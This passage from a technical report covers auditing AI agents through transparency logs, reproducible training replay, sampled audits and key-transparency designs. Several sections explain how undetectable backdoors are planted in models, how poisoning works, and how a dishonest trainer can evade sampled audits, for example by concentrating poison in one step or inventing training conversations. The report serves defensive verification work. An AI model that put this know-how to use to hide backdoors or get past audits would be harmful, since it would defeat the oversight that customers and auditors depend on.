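σ² / μ²

Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the time. Checking more often within the same period doesn't help, because the extra readings contain mostly noise.

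Nagaraj concludes that outsiders need periodic direct inspection of the weights as well as continuous testing. The longest safe interval between inspections is the total drift they can tolerate divided by the fastest rate of drift a developer might hide. If the weights could secretly move 0.01 units a day and the tolerance is 0.3 units, the interval is 30 days. The daily rate has to be an assumption, since nobody can measure hidden drift directly.

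Hashes, by contrast, reveal even the smallest change to the weights they cover, but not its effect. Together, the two checks give a monitor four possible results.

| | Test finds no difference | Test finds a difference |
|---|---|---|
| **New weights hash in the log** | The update probably had little effect on the tested behaviour | Compare the effect with the developer's stated reason |
| **No new entry in the log** | Either nothing changed or the change was too small for the test | Look for an unlogged change to the weights or to another part of the system |

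An auditor with access to the logged weights can catch a developer who logs a harmless model but deploys a different one by running the logged weights on secret questions and comparing the results with the live agent's answers. This also catches a developer who runs the logged model on attested hardware but edits its answers before they reach the customer, which attestation alone would miss. Like any behavioural test, it can miss differences that the questions don't reveal. Repeating the training would be a stronger check on how the logged weights were produced.

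### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that testers cannot find. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company can later sell applicants a small change to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

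The altered model checks those details for a hidden, valid digital signature. If it finds one, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, so the divergence would be zero on any reference set the tester could feasibly assemble.

This result assumes that testers can only send inputs and read outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has all the weights, but only for two simple kinds of model. Later work found that, for one of these, an attacker without the secret key could do as well as one with it.

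*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes that weakness and proves a stronger result for some deeper networks. The trainer changes only how it generates the random numbers in the first layer. The resulting weights are statistically so close to honestly trained ones that no test can reliably tell them apart, however much computing power it uses. The trainer keeps a secret pattern that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost unchanged. An attacker could use it to make a quite different input pass for a harmless one.

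The proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never alters, later layers that do not greatly magnify or shrink differences, and inputs made of whole numbers. Training changes the first layer of ordinary language models, so the proof does not cover them, but nobody has shown that their weights are safe from such backdoors.

Attackers who can only tamper with training data are in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the secret rule, a defender who has the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

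Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, so the result doesn't help a monitor who doesn't suspect one. It also doesn't apply to a developer who writes the rule directly into the weights.

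A log can still narrow the search for a backdoor. If somebody adds one to a model already in the log, the hash changes even when no test can detect a difference, so the monitor knows when the change happened and who approved it. The monitor gets no warning if the backdoor was there from the first entry or arrived in a routine update. Once someone discovers the backdoor by other means, customers can use the log to look up which versions contained it and how long they relied on those versions.

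### How long detection takes

The earlier formula for detection time ended when a reader downloaded the entry. Cloudflare's experience shows that it needs a fourth term:

time to detection ≤ *s* + *m* + *p* + *r*

The new term, *r*, is the time someone takes to review the entry and recognise the problem. As before, *s*, *m* and *p* are the delays for submission, merging and the monitor's next visit. One of Fina's certificates was issued on 24 May 2025, and Cloudflare recognised the problem 101 days later. If the log met a 24-hour merge delay, at least 100 of those days came from inadequate monitoring and review.

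Agents can do a lot of damage in that time. If an intruder uses a customer's stolen key to grant an agent permission to make 200-euro payments to an account the intruder controls, and the agent makes one payment a minute, the intruder receives 12,000 euros an hour.

| Arrangement | *s* | *m* | *p* | *r* | Time to detection | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificate rules, human review within a day | 0 | 24 h | 1 h | 24 h | 49 h | 588,000 euros |
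| Static log, human review within a day | 0 | 1 min | 1 h | 24 h | 25 h 1 min | 300,200 euros |
| Static log, automatic check | 0 | 1 min | 5 min | 1 min | 7 min | 1,400 euros |
| Static log, automatic check, grant starts an hour after submission | −60 min | 1 min | 5 min | 1 min | 53 min before the grant starts | None, if someone blocks it in time |

The automatic check could be an app on the customer's phone that compares each new grant with those the customer made in the app. A faster log saves about a day, but the loss stays large until review is also fast.

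Two strategies from Trillian fit this table. Under "Trust But Verify", the believer acts at once and a verifier checks the claim afterwards, while under "Verify Before Use" the believer waits before acting. The last row is a version of "Verify Before Use", and it works if the waiting period exceeds *m* + *p* + *r* by enough time to block the grant. A customer might accept an hour's wait before an agent can make payments, but not before it can read a calendar. An urgent security fix to the weights may not be able to wait.

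Weight updates take the longest to review because someone has to test them. A round of 2,900 questions would take more than a week at no more than 400 a day, roughly the rate at which Apple's service began to block devices. A change as brief as the cap on Claude Code's replies, which lasted four days, would end before the test did. An automatic hash comparison can raise the first alarm within minutes, and the behavioural tests that explain it follow later.

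### What an alert should trigger

An alert should include the entry, its inclusion proof and the cosigned tree head, so that the recipient can check the evidence without trusting the monitor. It should go to the believer and the arbiter as well as the developer, because the developer may be at fault. The misjudged reports at Cloudflare also suggest that each recipient needs a named contact and occasional drills with a harmless test entry.

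The response should depend on how much harm a false alarm would cause. If a customer doesn't recognise a payment grant, the gateway should suspend it immediately, because a wrongly suspended grant is easy to restore. The customer can then revoke the grant, replace the key and review every payment made since the grant took effect. If a memory no longer matches its seal, the agent's software should load a verified copy instead.

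Stopping an agent at every change in its weights would make continual learning impossible, so Nagaraj suggests three levels of response. Software would automatically record very small adjustments. A shift in the model's objectives would lead to 24 hours of testing alongside the live system. An entirely new objective would need human approval and direct inspection before release. The threshold for the middle level could be set to allow about one false alarm per 250 working days.

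A developer may also ignore an alert. Google had leverage over Symantec because Chrome could show warnings on the websites of Symantec's customers, and Microsoft could block Fina's certificates without waiting for Fina. No company seems to have similar control over how people reach AI agents. Until one does, the parties with the most power to make a developer respond are gateway operators, who can withhold credentials from an agent, and large customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

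## Reproducible builds and replayable training

Most of the hashes in an agent's log are claims that a monitor cannot test. The hash of the serving code, for example, identifies a file without showing what source code it came from. A reproducible build connects the file to its source. Reproducible Builds (2025), a project that promotes the practice, calls a build reproducible if "any party can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies" of the output from the same source code, build environment and instructions. If a log entry names those inputs and the hash of the output, anyone can repeat the build and compare hashes. A mismatch means that the developer signed a wrong or incomplete entry.

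### A firmware log that anyone can check

Armory Drive is a software package that turns the USB armory, a computer the size of a memory stick, into encrypted storage. According to its documentation, *armory drive*, installing a release signed by the security company F-Secure permanently writes F-Secure's keys into the device. The device then accepts only releases that F-Secure has signed, so owners can't install a copy they compiled themselves.

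In *Armored Witness*, Barisani points out that reproducible builds and tamper-evident records together make it possible to verify firmware on hardware locked in this way. The log makes it risky for the company to secretly give one customer a special release. Rebuilding the firmware shows whether the release everyone receives came from the published source.

The purpose-built devices that volunteers run as log witnesses use the same hardware and have their own firmware log. *verify build* documents a program that checks the entries:

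1. It reads a signed entry, which names the version of the source code, the compiler and the expected hash.
2. It fetches that source code and compiler and builds the firmware.
3. It hashes the result and compares it with the entry.
4. If the hashes differ, it keeps the files from the failed build so that somebody can investigate.

A matching rebuild doesn't show that the source code is harmless. The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning was in the source, so a rebuild would have reproduced it. But if the source is public, outsiders can at least read what changed.

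### How close AI services come

The attested services from Apple, Meta and Google described earlier all fell short of this standard when outsiders last examined them. *Safety cases we can check together* says that proprietary operating systems now normally have reproducible builds, while AI models are released without any comparable identity. The paper is right about AI models but seems to overstate the case for operating systems, since outsiders can't rebuild Apple's server software.

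Making an existing build reproducible can take a lot of work, because details such as the time of the build often end up in the output. *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes an alternative in which a machine with attested hardware downloads the source code, commits to its hash and runs the build in an isolated environment. The hardware then signs a certificate linking the source hash to the finished file, which is recorded in a transparency log. Developers need to change much less and nobody has to repeat the build, but this approach requires trusting the hardware.

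This could suit an AI company that keeps its source code secret. The certificate would tie each release to one version of the source, which an auditor could inspect later under a confidentiality agreement.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Rebuilding weights means repeating the training, which is harder than repeating a software build. The highest grade in the Linux Foundation's framework for model openness covers 17 components, including the raw training data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) notes that someone who has all 17 may still not get identical weights.

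One reason is rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that. Suppose a computer adds 16,777,216, 1 and 1:

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the first line, the computer rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216 twice. In the second, it adds the small numbers first, so the result is exact.

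Training involves an enormous number of long sums. A GPU splits each sum across thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. The results differ only in their last digits, but those differences carry into the next step, so the final weights have a different hash.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe several other causes and how they removed them.

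| Cause | What differs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | Chips and clusters group long sums differently | One fixed order everywhere |
| Fused operations | Some chips round *a* × *b* + *c* once, others twice | Always round twice |
| Tiny values | Apple's GPUs treat the numbers closest to zero as zero; NVIDIA's keep them by default | Treat them as zero everywhere |
| Random numbers | The same seed gives different numbers on different chips | Calculate each number from the seed and its position |
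| Division | Some chips multiply by a rounded reciprocal instead of dividing | Always multiply by the same reciprocal |
| Data order | Adding or removing GPUs changes which examples go together | One fixed sequence for the whole run |

A calculator that keeps three significant digits can illustrate fused operations. If it computes 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 in two steps, it rounds the product from 1.5129 to 1.51 and returns 0. If it rounds only at the end, as a fused operation does, it returns 0.0029.

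Standard training software often has a "deterministic" mode, which makes a run repeatable on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues wanted a run to produce the same bits on different kinds of hardware, which is a much stricter requirement.

Another approach is to use integers instead of floating-point numbers, because the order of addition doesn't affect an integer sum. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes software that runs existing models this way. A model with 107 billion parameters gave the same hash on one computer as when split across three. The software doesn't train models, though, and Karim doesn't claim that it is faster. Converting a model also changes it slightly. In a test on a small model, the integer version chose the same top word as the original at 509 of 512 positions. A developer would therefore have to serve the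 integer version to customers for an outsider's replay to match.

### OPEN-1B

In September 2026, Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that Donaghy and colleagues designed so that anyone could check its training. The release includes the training data, the code, a hash for every training step and a saved version of the model for every 100 steps. The release's audit program lets a single computer repeat any step and get exactly the same bits. The program works on consumer NVIDIA graphics cards, ordinary processors and Apple's chips.

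The original run used 48 GPUs in six machines. To repeat one step, the audit program does the work of all 48 in turn:

1. It loads the weights as they were before the step, along with the optimiser state (running averages that affect the size of each update).
2. It reconstructs the batches of text that each GPU processed.
3. It calculates each GPU's gradient, which shows how the weights should change to fit that text better, and adds the gradients in the order the cluster used.
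4. It updates the weights, hashes the result and compares the hash with the published one.

At the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report, a single GPU of the kind they used would need about 15 minutes to replay one training step and almost two and a half years to replay all of the run's roughly 85,000 steps. They therefore want many volunteers to certify individual steps. The published model versions are 100 steps apart, so a volunteer who picks a step just before the next saved version would presumably have to replay the 99 before it, which adds about a day.

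Reproducible training is also slower for the developer. On one machine with eight GPUs, standard software trained the same design 6.8 times as fast. On six machines the gap narrowed to 5.2 times, mainly because the standard software lost more speed to communication between machines. These figures understate the slowdown from reproducibility, because OPEN-1B's largest calculations used 8-bit integers while the standard software used a slower 16-bit format. When both used 16 bits, the reproducible version was 12.2 times slower on one machine.

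Hashing adds about 6 seconds to every training step, which was 4.9% of the step time on one machine and 21.4% on six, where the rest of the step finished sooner. With hashing included, OPEN-1B trained about 6.7 times more slowly on six machines than it would with standard software. At that ratio, its 27.8 days of training would have taken about four days with standard software. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs, but the slow arithmetic would remain. They could train on only about a tenth of the data used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scores lower on benchmarks.

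If volunteers replayed every step, they would discover any training on undisclosed data. They would also catch tampering with the model's initial random numbers, the method Bogdanov and colleagues used to plant their undetectable backdoors. They would miss poisoned examples in the published data unless somebody recognised them as poison.

The volunteers also depend on Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, which the paper calls proprietary. An error in the library could mislead everyone who uses it, much as the bug in the 1F916 Protocol Project's verifier could have. A second library, written by an independent team, would make the audits more convincing.

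### Replaying a sample of steps

Few developers will accept a sevenfold slowdown, and few auditors can repeat an entire training run. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, offer a cheaper check for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model:

1. During training, the provider commits to a record of each step and regularly saves the complete training state. This includes the random-number generator and the position in the data as well as the weights, since all of them affect the next step.
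2. After the last step, the provider seals the records so that it can't alter them.
3. The auditor then chooses steps at random.
4. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, replays the training up to that step and compares the results.

Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. They also planted three faults in a 100-step run on a 7-billion-parameter model and chose ten steps at random to audit. The audit stopped at the eighth, where the provider had reported an update of size zero but the replay gave about 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds and the training itself took 363, so even a partial audit can take a substantial fraction of the training time.

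For the 7-billion-parameter model, making the training repeatable and recording it added 13% to 50% to the running time, depending on the length of the training texts. This overhead is far lower than OPEN-1B's, largely because the auditor has to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. Letting people check the training on any hardware adds much more time.

The provider must not be able to predict which steps will be checked, or it could cheat in the others. In the full design, the choice depends on drand, a public service that regularly publishes new random values, so outsiders could confirm that the auditor didn't pick convenient steps. The audit of the 7-billion-parameter model used locally generated random numbers instead, and only a much smaller test used drand. That test divided the work into 20 units, one of them fake, and drand's value selected three units to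 check, including the fake one.

That was lucky. If one of *n* units is bad and the auditor checks *q* different units, the chance that every choice misses it is

(*n* − 1)/*n* × (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1) × … × (*n* − *q*)/(*n* − *q* + 1) = (*n* − *q*)/*n*

Everything between the first denominator and the last numerator cancels, so the chance of choosing the bad unit is *q*/*n*, or 3/20 = 15% in this test. The auditor would have to check 19 of the 20 units for a 95% chance.

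Replaying from a saved state can improve the odds. If the provider saves its state after every five units, an auditor who chooses unit 8, 9 or 10 starts after unit 5 and passes through unit 7 on the way. Four of the 20 choices now expose the fake, and the chance of making at least one of them is

1 − (16 × 15 × 14)/(20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 51%

The auditor pays for this by replaying more units.

Sampling works well against a provider that cheats often, for example by skipping half the training to save money. With ten checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance of catching at least one bad step is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. But planting a backdoor may take very little cheating. Donaghy and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Souly and colleagues found that poisoning attacks need "a near-constant number of poison samples" even as models get larger. If an attacker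 could fit those samples into one of the 200 steps, ten direct checks would miss it 95% of the time.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of choosing a bad step by concentrating on steps with unusual reported results. This helped when they had secretly quadrupled the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Of 15 such steps, 9 ranked among the most unusual 15%, compared with only 1 of 15 skipped updates. For the same chance of choosing a bad step, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests but raised it by 38% in a third. The time savings in practice are uncertain because they used their knowledge of the planted faults to decide how many steps to check. A dishonest provider could also make its reports look normal.

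The longer a developer keeps cheating, the more likely regular audits are to catch it. If auditors check 3 of 20 units in each update, a developer that fakes one unit in each of 20 updates has a 96% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.85²⁰). But a developer that needs only one backdoor can fake one unit in a single update, with a 15% chance of being caught, and behave honestly afterwards.

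### Checks that keep the weights secret

An auditor who uses ReplayAudit sees the model's weights, which companies that fine-tune their own secret models for customers won't allow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for these companies called AFTUNE. The provider divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps, and gives the customer hashes of the numbers that enter and leave each block. The customer later chooses blocks to check. An attested processor at the provider's site recomputes them and reports whether the results match the hashes, without revealing the weights.

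AFTUNE accepts any result within a small tolerance rather than requiring identical bits, because the attested processor rounds differently from the GPUs that did the training. An attacker might try to hide changes within that tolerance, but Jin and colleagues found that successful tampering with the weights during training required changes far larger than the rounding errors. AFTUNE can also check a model's answers, but in a common 16-bit format, some harmful changes were no larger than normal rounding errors, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32 bits for those checks.

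For a 14-billion-parameter model, AFTUNE made training 11% to 28% slower, and checking one block took 30 to 122 seconds. It also stored at least 179 GB of intermediate data for every 2,048 training examples. If storage grows in proportion, fine-tuning on 100,000 examples would produce almost 9 TB.

Jin and colleagues also calculate the odds of catching a backdoor that an earlier experiment created with 1,401 poisoned examples. These examples would affect at least 22 of the blocks where data enters the model. If the customer checks 10% of these blocks, the chance of checking at least one of the 22 is 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%. For a backdoor that needed only one block, the chance would be 10%.

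Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, instead address whether a model was trained on the data its developer declared. (Their "witnesses" are certificates about training, not the witnesses that cosign tree heads.) A program running beside the training software records a hash of each batch of data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after each update. It also replays about 1% of the updates during the run. The fingerprints make it hard to swap the weights between updates, and the replays test whether the updates were computed as claimed. Anyone can later check the resulting certificate on an ordinary processor.

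The method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a model with 2 billion parameters. In tests on a smaller model, it caught nearly every attack that changed as much data as earlier poisoning research suggests is needed to matter. But those attacks were spread evenly over the training run. An attacker who could fit all the poison into one update would face only about a 1% chance of having that update replayed.

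The larger weakness is that the checking program runs on the trainer's own computer. In the formal design, a cryptographic proof shows that the program ran correctly. Liu and Sharma's faster version instead disguises the program's code and assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. That may be enough to discourage cheating on an academic leaderboard, one of its intended uses, but it offers much less assurance against an AI company with skilled engineers and months to study the program.

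| System | What a successful check shows | What the public has to trust | Measured cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | The replayed steps follow exactly from the published data and code | Gensyn's library | Training 5.2 to 6.8 times slower, before hashing |
| ReplayAudit | The sampled steps match the sealed records exactly | An auditor who sees the data and weights | 13% to 50% more time at 7 billion parameters |
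| AFTUNE | The sampled blocks match within a tolerance | The maker of the attested processor | 11% to 28% more time at 14 billion parameters, plus storage |
| Training Witnesses | The declared data produced the model, with about 1% of updates replayed | A disguised program on the trainer's computer | Up to 19% more time at 2 billion parameters |

### Updates learned from private data

Many persistent agents will learn from conversations, emails and business records that nobody can publish. Replaying an update requires the exact training data, so the public can't do it. *Safety cases we can check together* suggests that developers deposit a copy of each deployed model with a third party and reveal it once it is no longer dangerous. A model may become safe to release after a few years, but waiting doesn't make it acceptable to publish private training data, such as a user's medical questions.

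Training is easiest to verify when an adapter was trained on only one customer's data, because the customer already has the data and can replay the training or hire someone to do it. ReplayAudit was designed for this arrangement, and AFTUNE covers cases where the developer won't reveal the weights.

An adapter trained on thousands of users' conversations is harder, because no user may see the others' data. One solution is a trusted auditor. Suppose entry 3 of the seven-entry log, which replaces the adapter, records training on private support conversations. The developer could add a training record like this one:

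```
starting adapter:    sha256:7d10...
new adapter:         sha256:e3b9...
base weights:        sha256:a07e...
training code:       sha256:5ac2...
settings and seed:   sha256:19f7...
software and GPU:    sha256:7e31...
training data:       sha256:c40b...   (private)
step records:        sha256:b85d...   (400 steps)
steps to audit:      60, chosen by the first drand value
                     after the log accepts this entry
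```

The auditor would receive the data, replay the 60 steps and publish a signed result as a new log entry. Outsiders could confirm that the drand value selected those steps and that the result refers to the right adapter. Xia and colleagues warn that the draw is fair only if the provider can't seal several versions of its records and keep the one with the most convenient draw. In a public log, the abandoned versions would remain visible.

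Outsiders would still have to trust that the auditor did the work and reported it honestly. Two auditors, one of them chosen by a regulator or a consumer group, would reduce the risk of a skipped or misreported audit. The audit also has to happen quickly, because if a user deletes a conversation first, nobody can replay the training steps that used it. Until the audit is done, the developer has to protect the saved training data, including intermediate values like those AFTUNE stores, which may reveal parts of the original text.

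Attested hardware could do the replay without showing the data to an auditor. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a system that does this for a model's answers:

1. The operator publishes each request and answer in encrypted form, with a signed receipt.
2. Anyone can challenge an answer within a fixed period.
3. A group of verifiers start attested machines with the approved software.
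4. Several organisations each hold part of the decryption key, and they release their parts only to those machines.
5. The machines decrypt the request, run the model again and vote on whether the answer is identical, byte for byte.

The final comparison is simple because EigenAI makes the model's output repeatable on a given type of GPU. The same procedure could work for training steps if the developer used deterministic software like ReplayAudit's. However, publishing encrypted training data would be reckless, since anyone could copy it and wait for the key to leak. Publishing only the hashes and sending the encrypted data directly to the attested machines would be safer.

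Those machines should be at an auditor's premises, out of reach of the developer's staff. The auditor would run the hardware but could not easily read the data.

Even a perfect replay shows only that the adapter follows from the data the developer committed to. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the provider has declared. A developer could invent a few users, write conversations that teach the agent a backdoor, and include them in the training data, and every replayed step would still pass. Anyone could search public data for such conversations, but only the auditor can search private data. The auditor therefore needs permission to read a sample of the conversations and to confirm with some of the users that they are real.

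## Public logging of private and secret state

The details that make a log entry useful to an auditor can also make it useful to a thief or a competitor. Anyone who reads the payment permission shown earlier learns that payments of up to 50 euros go through without confirmation. A memory entry might mention a customer's illness, and rivals might learn from a manifest whose model a company has licensed. But if the developer keeps such entries out of the log, outsiders can't detect a false one.

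A public log can record private data as a commitment, which is a value that fixes the data without revealing it. Whoever holds the data can later open the commitment to a chosen person, who checks the data against the public value.

### Why a plain hash leaks

A plain hash makes changes to the data detectable but does not always hide the data. Although nobody can reverse SHA-256, anyone can hash guesses and look for a match. If the log contains the hash of "payment limit: 200 euros", a reader can try every whole-euro limit up to 100,000 in well under a second. Trying all ten-digit phone numbers takes about ten seconds at a billion hashes per second, a rate one good graphics card can reach. The memory seals described earlier are also plain hashes, so they hide a long diary far better than a one-line note.

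A large secret file is too big to guess from its plain hash, but anyone who has a copy can recognize it. For example, if a manifest lists the plain hash of base weights that come from an openly published model, anyone can hash the public file and identify the model.

A salted commitment prevents both by adding a long random number, the salt, before hashing:

commitment = H(salt ‖ item)

A secret 32-byte salt leaves a reader who guesses the limit correctly with 2²⁵⁶ possible salts to try. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the item and the salt, and the auditor repeats the calculation. The developer can't open the commitment as a different item without finding two inputs with the same hash.

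Every salt must have the same length. Otherwise a developer who committed to "1200 euros" could move the 1 to the end of the salt and open the same hash as "200 euros". Each field also needs its own salt, so that showing an auditor the payment limit doesn't help them guess the payee. If a field hasn't changed since the last entry, the developer can repeat the old commitment. Outsiders can still see that only the adapter changed, but they can't identify either version.

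### What timing and frequency reveal

Commitments hide what entries contain but not how many there are or when they arrive. One of Nagaraj's schemes logs an update only when a model's behaviour has changed by a set amount. An unusually long gap between entries may mean that the developer is hiding updates, and competitors can use the gaps to estimate how fast the developer is retraining. The timing of permission entries can reveal more personal information. Two weeks with few entries in August suggest that the agent's owner is on holiday, and a burst of revocations at night suggests a break-in.

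Publishing entries in large batches blurs this. According to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025), the log behind that messaging app takes in hundreds of thousands of new entries about every two minutes, so a single change is hard to pick out. A company with three customers has too few changes for this to work, but it could publish the same number of entries every hour by adding dummies that look like real ones. Each dummy should be a commitment to the word "dummy", so that the operator can't pass off a hidden grant as padding when an auditor asks to open it.

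Padding also hides the gaps from honest monitors. An hourly schedule can delay detection by up to an hour, which would increase the loss in the earlier example of a stolen key by up to 12,000 euros.

### Key transparency

Encrypted messaging apps already use a design called key transparency, which is close to what agents need. To send Alice a message, Bob's app asks the provider's server for her public key. A compromised server could supply an attacker's key instead, letting the attacker read the message and forward it to Alice. A public log of keys would expose the swap, but it would also list everyone's phone numbers, which few users would accept. Key transparency lets each user check their own record while others learn almost nothing about it.

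Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015), in *CONIKS*, set out the basic design:

1. The provider gives each username a position, called an index, in the hash tree of a verifiable map.
2. At that position it stores a commitment to the username and public key.
3. At regular intervals, called epochs, it signs the root of the tree together with a hash of the previous signed root.
4. In every epoch, each user's app fetches its own entry and checks that the key is right.

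The index can't be a plain hash of the username. A proof about Alice's entry shows whether other users' indexes start with the same bits as hers, so an attacker could hash millions of likely usernames and find out which ones might be in the directory. CONIKS instead computes

index = H(F(username))

F is a verifiable random function, or in CONIKS a slightly simpler relative of one. Only the provider can compute it, because it requires a secret key, but the provider can prove to anyone that a result is correct. Because F always gives the same result for the same name, the provider can't store two entries for Alice in different places and show the correct one to her and the false one to Bob.

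When Bob looks up Alice, the server sends him her key, the opened commitment, the proof for her index and the hashes that connect her entry to the signed root. If she has no entry, the server can prove that too. As with an ordinary log, a provider that shows Alice and Bob different trees has to maintain both forever.

Melara and colleagues estimated that an app would download 17.6 kB a day to monitor its own entry, for a provider with about 4.3 billion users and hourly epochs. But the app has to check every epoch, including any it missed while the phone was off. A later system, SEEMless, keeps all versions of a key in one growing tree, so an owner can check the whole history at once. In *Parakeet*, Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues estimated that SEEMless would need about 27 TB of storage in its first year at WhatsApp's scale, and they designed a more compact version.

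### WhatsApp, Messenger and Signal

WhatsApp built its system on both designs. WhatsApp (2023) describes a directory that queues new keys and publishes a new signed root every five minutes. With each root, it publishes a proof that the directory has only grown, and it keeps the proofs in storage that blocks deletion for at least five years. Anyone can check these proofs, but few people have the equipment to do so. Lawlor and Lewi, in *WhatsApp Key Transparency*, put each proof at about 200 MB, or roughly 58 GB a day at one proof every five minutes. Proof size grows in proportion to *M* log *N*, where *M* is the number of updates and *N* is the number of entries in the tree.

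Cloudflare has checked the proofs as an outside auditor since 2024. Meunier and Galicer explain in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that it signs each epoch as it arrives, to confirm that it has seen only one version, and verifies the much larger proof later. A root can therefore carry Cloudflare's signature for a while before anyone outside has confirmed that its tree is sound. Cloudflare sees only hashes, not names, phone numbers or keys.

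Scale has caused trouble even without an attack. WhatsApp's log once failed to publish, and the backlog made the next proofs six times larger, which was more than Cloudflare had planned for. In *Auditing Key Transparency*, Galicer, Meunier and Lewi say there are so few auditors partly because of the cost of auditing at this scale, a shortage of expertise, and too many incompatible designs. Cloudflare also audits Messenger, whose directory had grown to billions of entries by November 2025.

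Signal launched its own version in August 2026. Its app requires signatures from three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits (2026) wrote its auditing software from scratch, so a bug in Signal's code is less likely to mislead all three. The signatures may be up to seven days old, so a malicious server could maintain a split view for a week before users saw warnings. That delay may be tolerable for a messenger, but a week of payments by the agent with the stolen key comes to about 2 million euros. A payment gateway should therefore require signatures that are only minutes old.

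Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026) argue in *Signal and Ready to MINGLE* that relying on a few auditors creates a central bottleneck of trust, and they propose gossip within the messenger itself.

### One agent's record in a private map

The same parts can hold an agent's permissions and memory.

| Part | In a messenger | For one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Private index | Computed from a phone number and key version | Computed from an agent number, the kind of record and its version |
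| Commitment | Hides a public key | Hides a signed grant, or the hash of the agent's memory |
| Signed root | Covers every user | Covers every customer's agent |
| Owner's check | The phone compares the listed key with its own | The customer's app compares the listed grants with those the customer made |
| Outside auditor | Confirms that the map follows its rules and has one version | Does the same without seeing a grant or memory |

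Parakeet's method of retiring old keys would also help with revoked permissions. When Alice replaces her first key, the server adds "Alice|2" for the new key and "Alice|1|stale" for the old one to the map together. If a customer revoked version 1 of a payment permission, the operator would add a "stale" label for it. Before each payment, the gateway would ask for proof that the grant is in the map and that its "stale" label isn't. In a log arranged by time, the gateway would have to search all the entries after the grant to check that it hadn't been revoked.

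WhatsApp's server returns "pending" when a new key is still in the queue, and the app tries again later. A gateway that receives this response should hold the payment.

Model versions and serving code affect every customer, so they belong in the ordinary public log, with salted commitments for the secret fields. In a private map, no reader could notice if two manifests had the same number.

### Who looks if the owner does not

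Auditors can't tell a false record from a true one. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes an attacker who takes over the server and records a false key for Alice by the proper procedure. Every audit passes, and only Alice can recognise the key as false. Signal's app therefore checks each user's own record automatically.

An app that checks only the latest version of a key could miss an attacker who records a false key, uses it and then restores the right one. This is the same trick as the briefly granted permission described earlier. In 2023 WhatsApp's apps couldn't yet request a key's history, so they could have missed such an attack.

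A user may also recognise a false record without being able to prove it false. Under CONIKS's default policy, a provider may replace a key without a signature from the old one, because people lose their phones. The user can then see the false key but can't prove that she never asked for it. A stricter option requires the old key's signature, but a user who loses that key loses control of the name. Permission grants signed by the customer give the stronger kind of evidence, but most memory changes can't be signed this way because the agent makes them without asking.

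Some owners will never check their agent's record. An employee may set up an agent and then leave the company, or a customer may delete the app and forget that the agent still runs. Volunteers can't search a private map for suspicious grants, whereas outsiders could find Symantec's certificates for unregistered domains because anyone could read the certificate logs. Customers should therefore be able to name a delegate, such as a bank or an employer's security team, and give it the salts for their permissions but not for their memories. If neither the customer nor the delegate has confirmed the record for a week, the gateway could suspend the riskiest permissions.

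### Erasure in an append-only log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have a company erase their personal data. Deleting an entry from an append-only log breaks the log's proofs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, has addressed the same problem for blockchains. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) partly exclude ledgers that one organisation runs for itself, so they apply to a developer's log mainly by analogy. The guidelines reject technical impossibility as an excuse and require operators to plan for erasure from the start.

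| What the log holds | What the operator destroys | What stays provable | The EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | The text, kept elsewhere | Anyone who guesses the text can confirm it | Generally not enough protection on a public chain |
| Encrypted text | The key | An entry existed at that time | Still personal data, and readable if someone breaks the encryption or has copied the key |
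| Salted or keyed hash | The text and the salt or key | An entry existed at that time | Personal data, but nobody should be able to link it to the text afterwards if the salt was random and never leaked |
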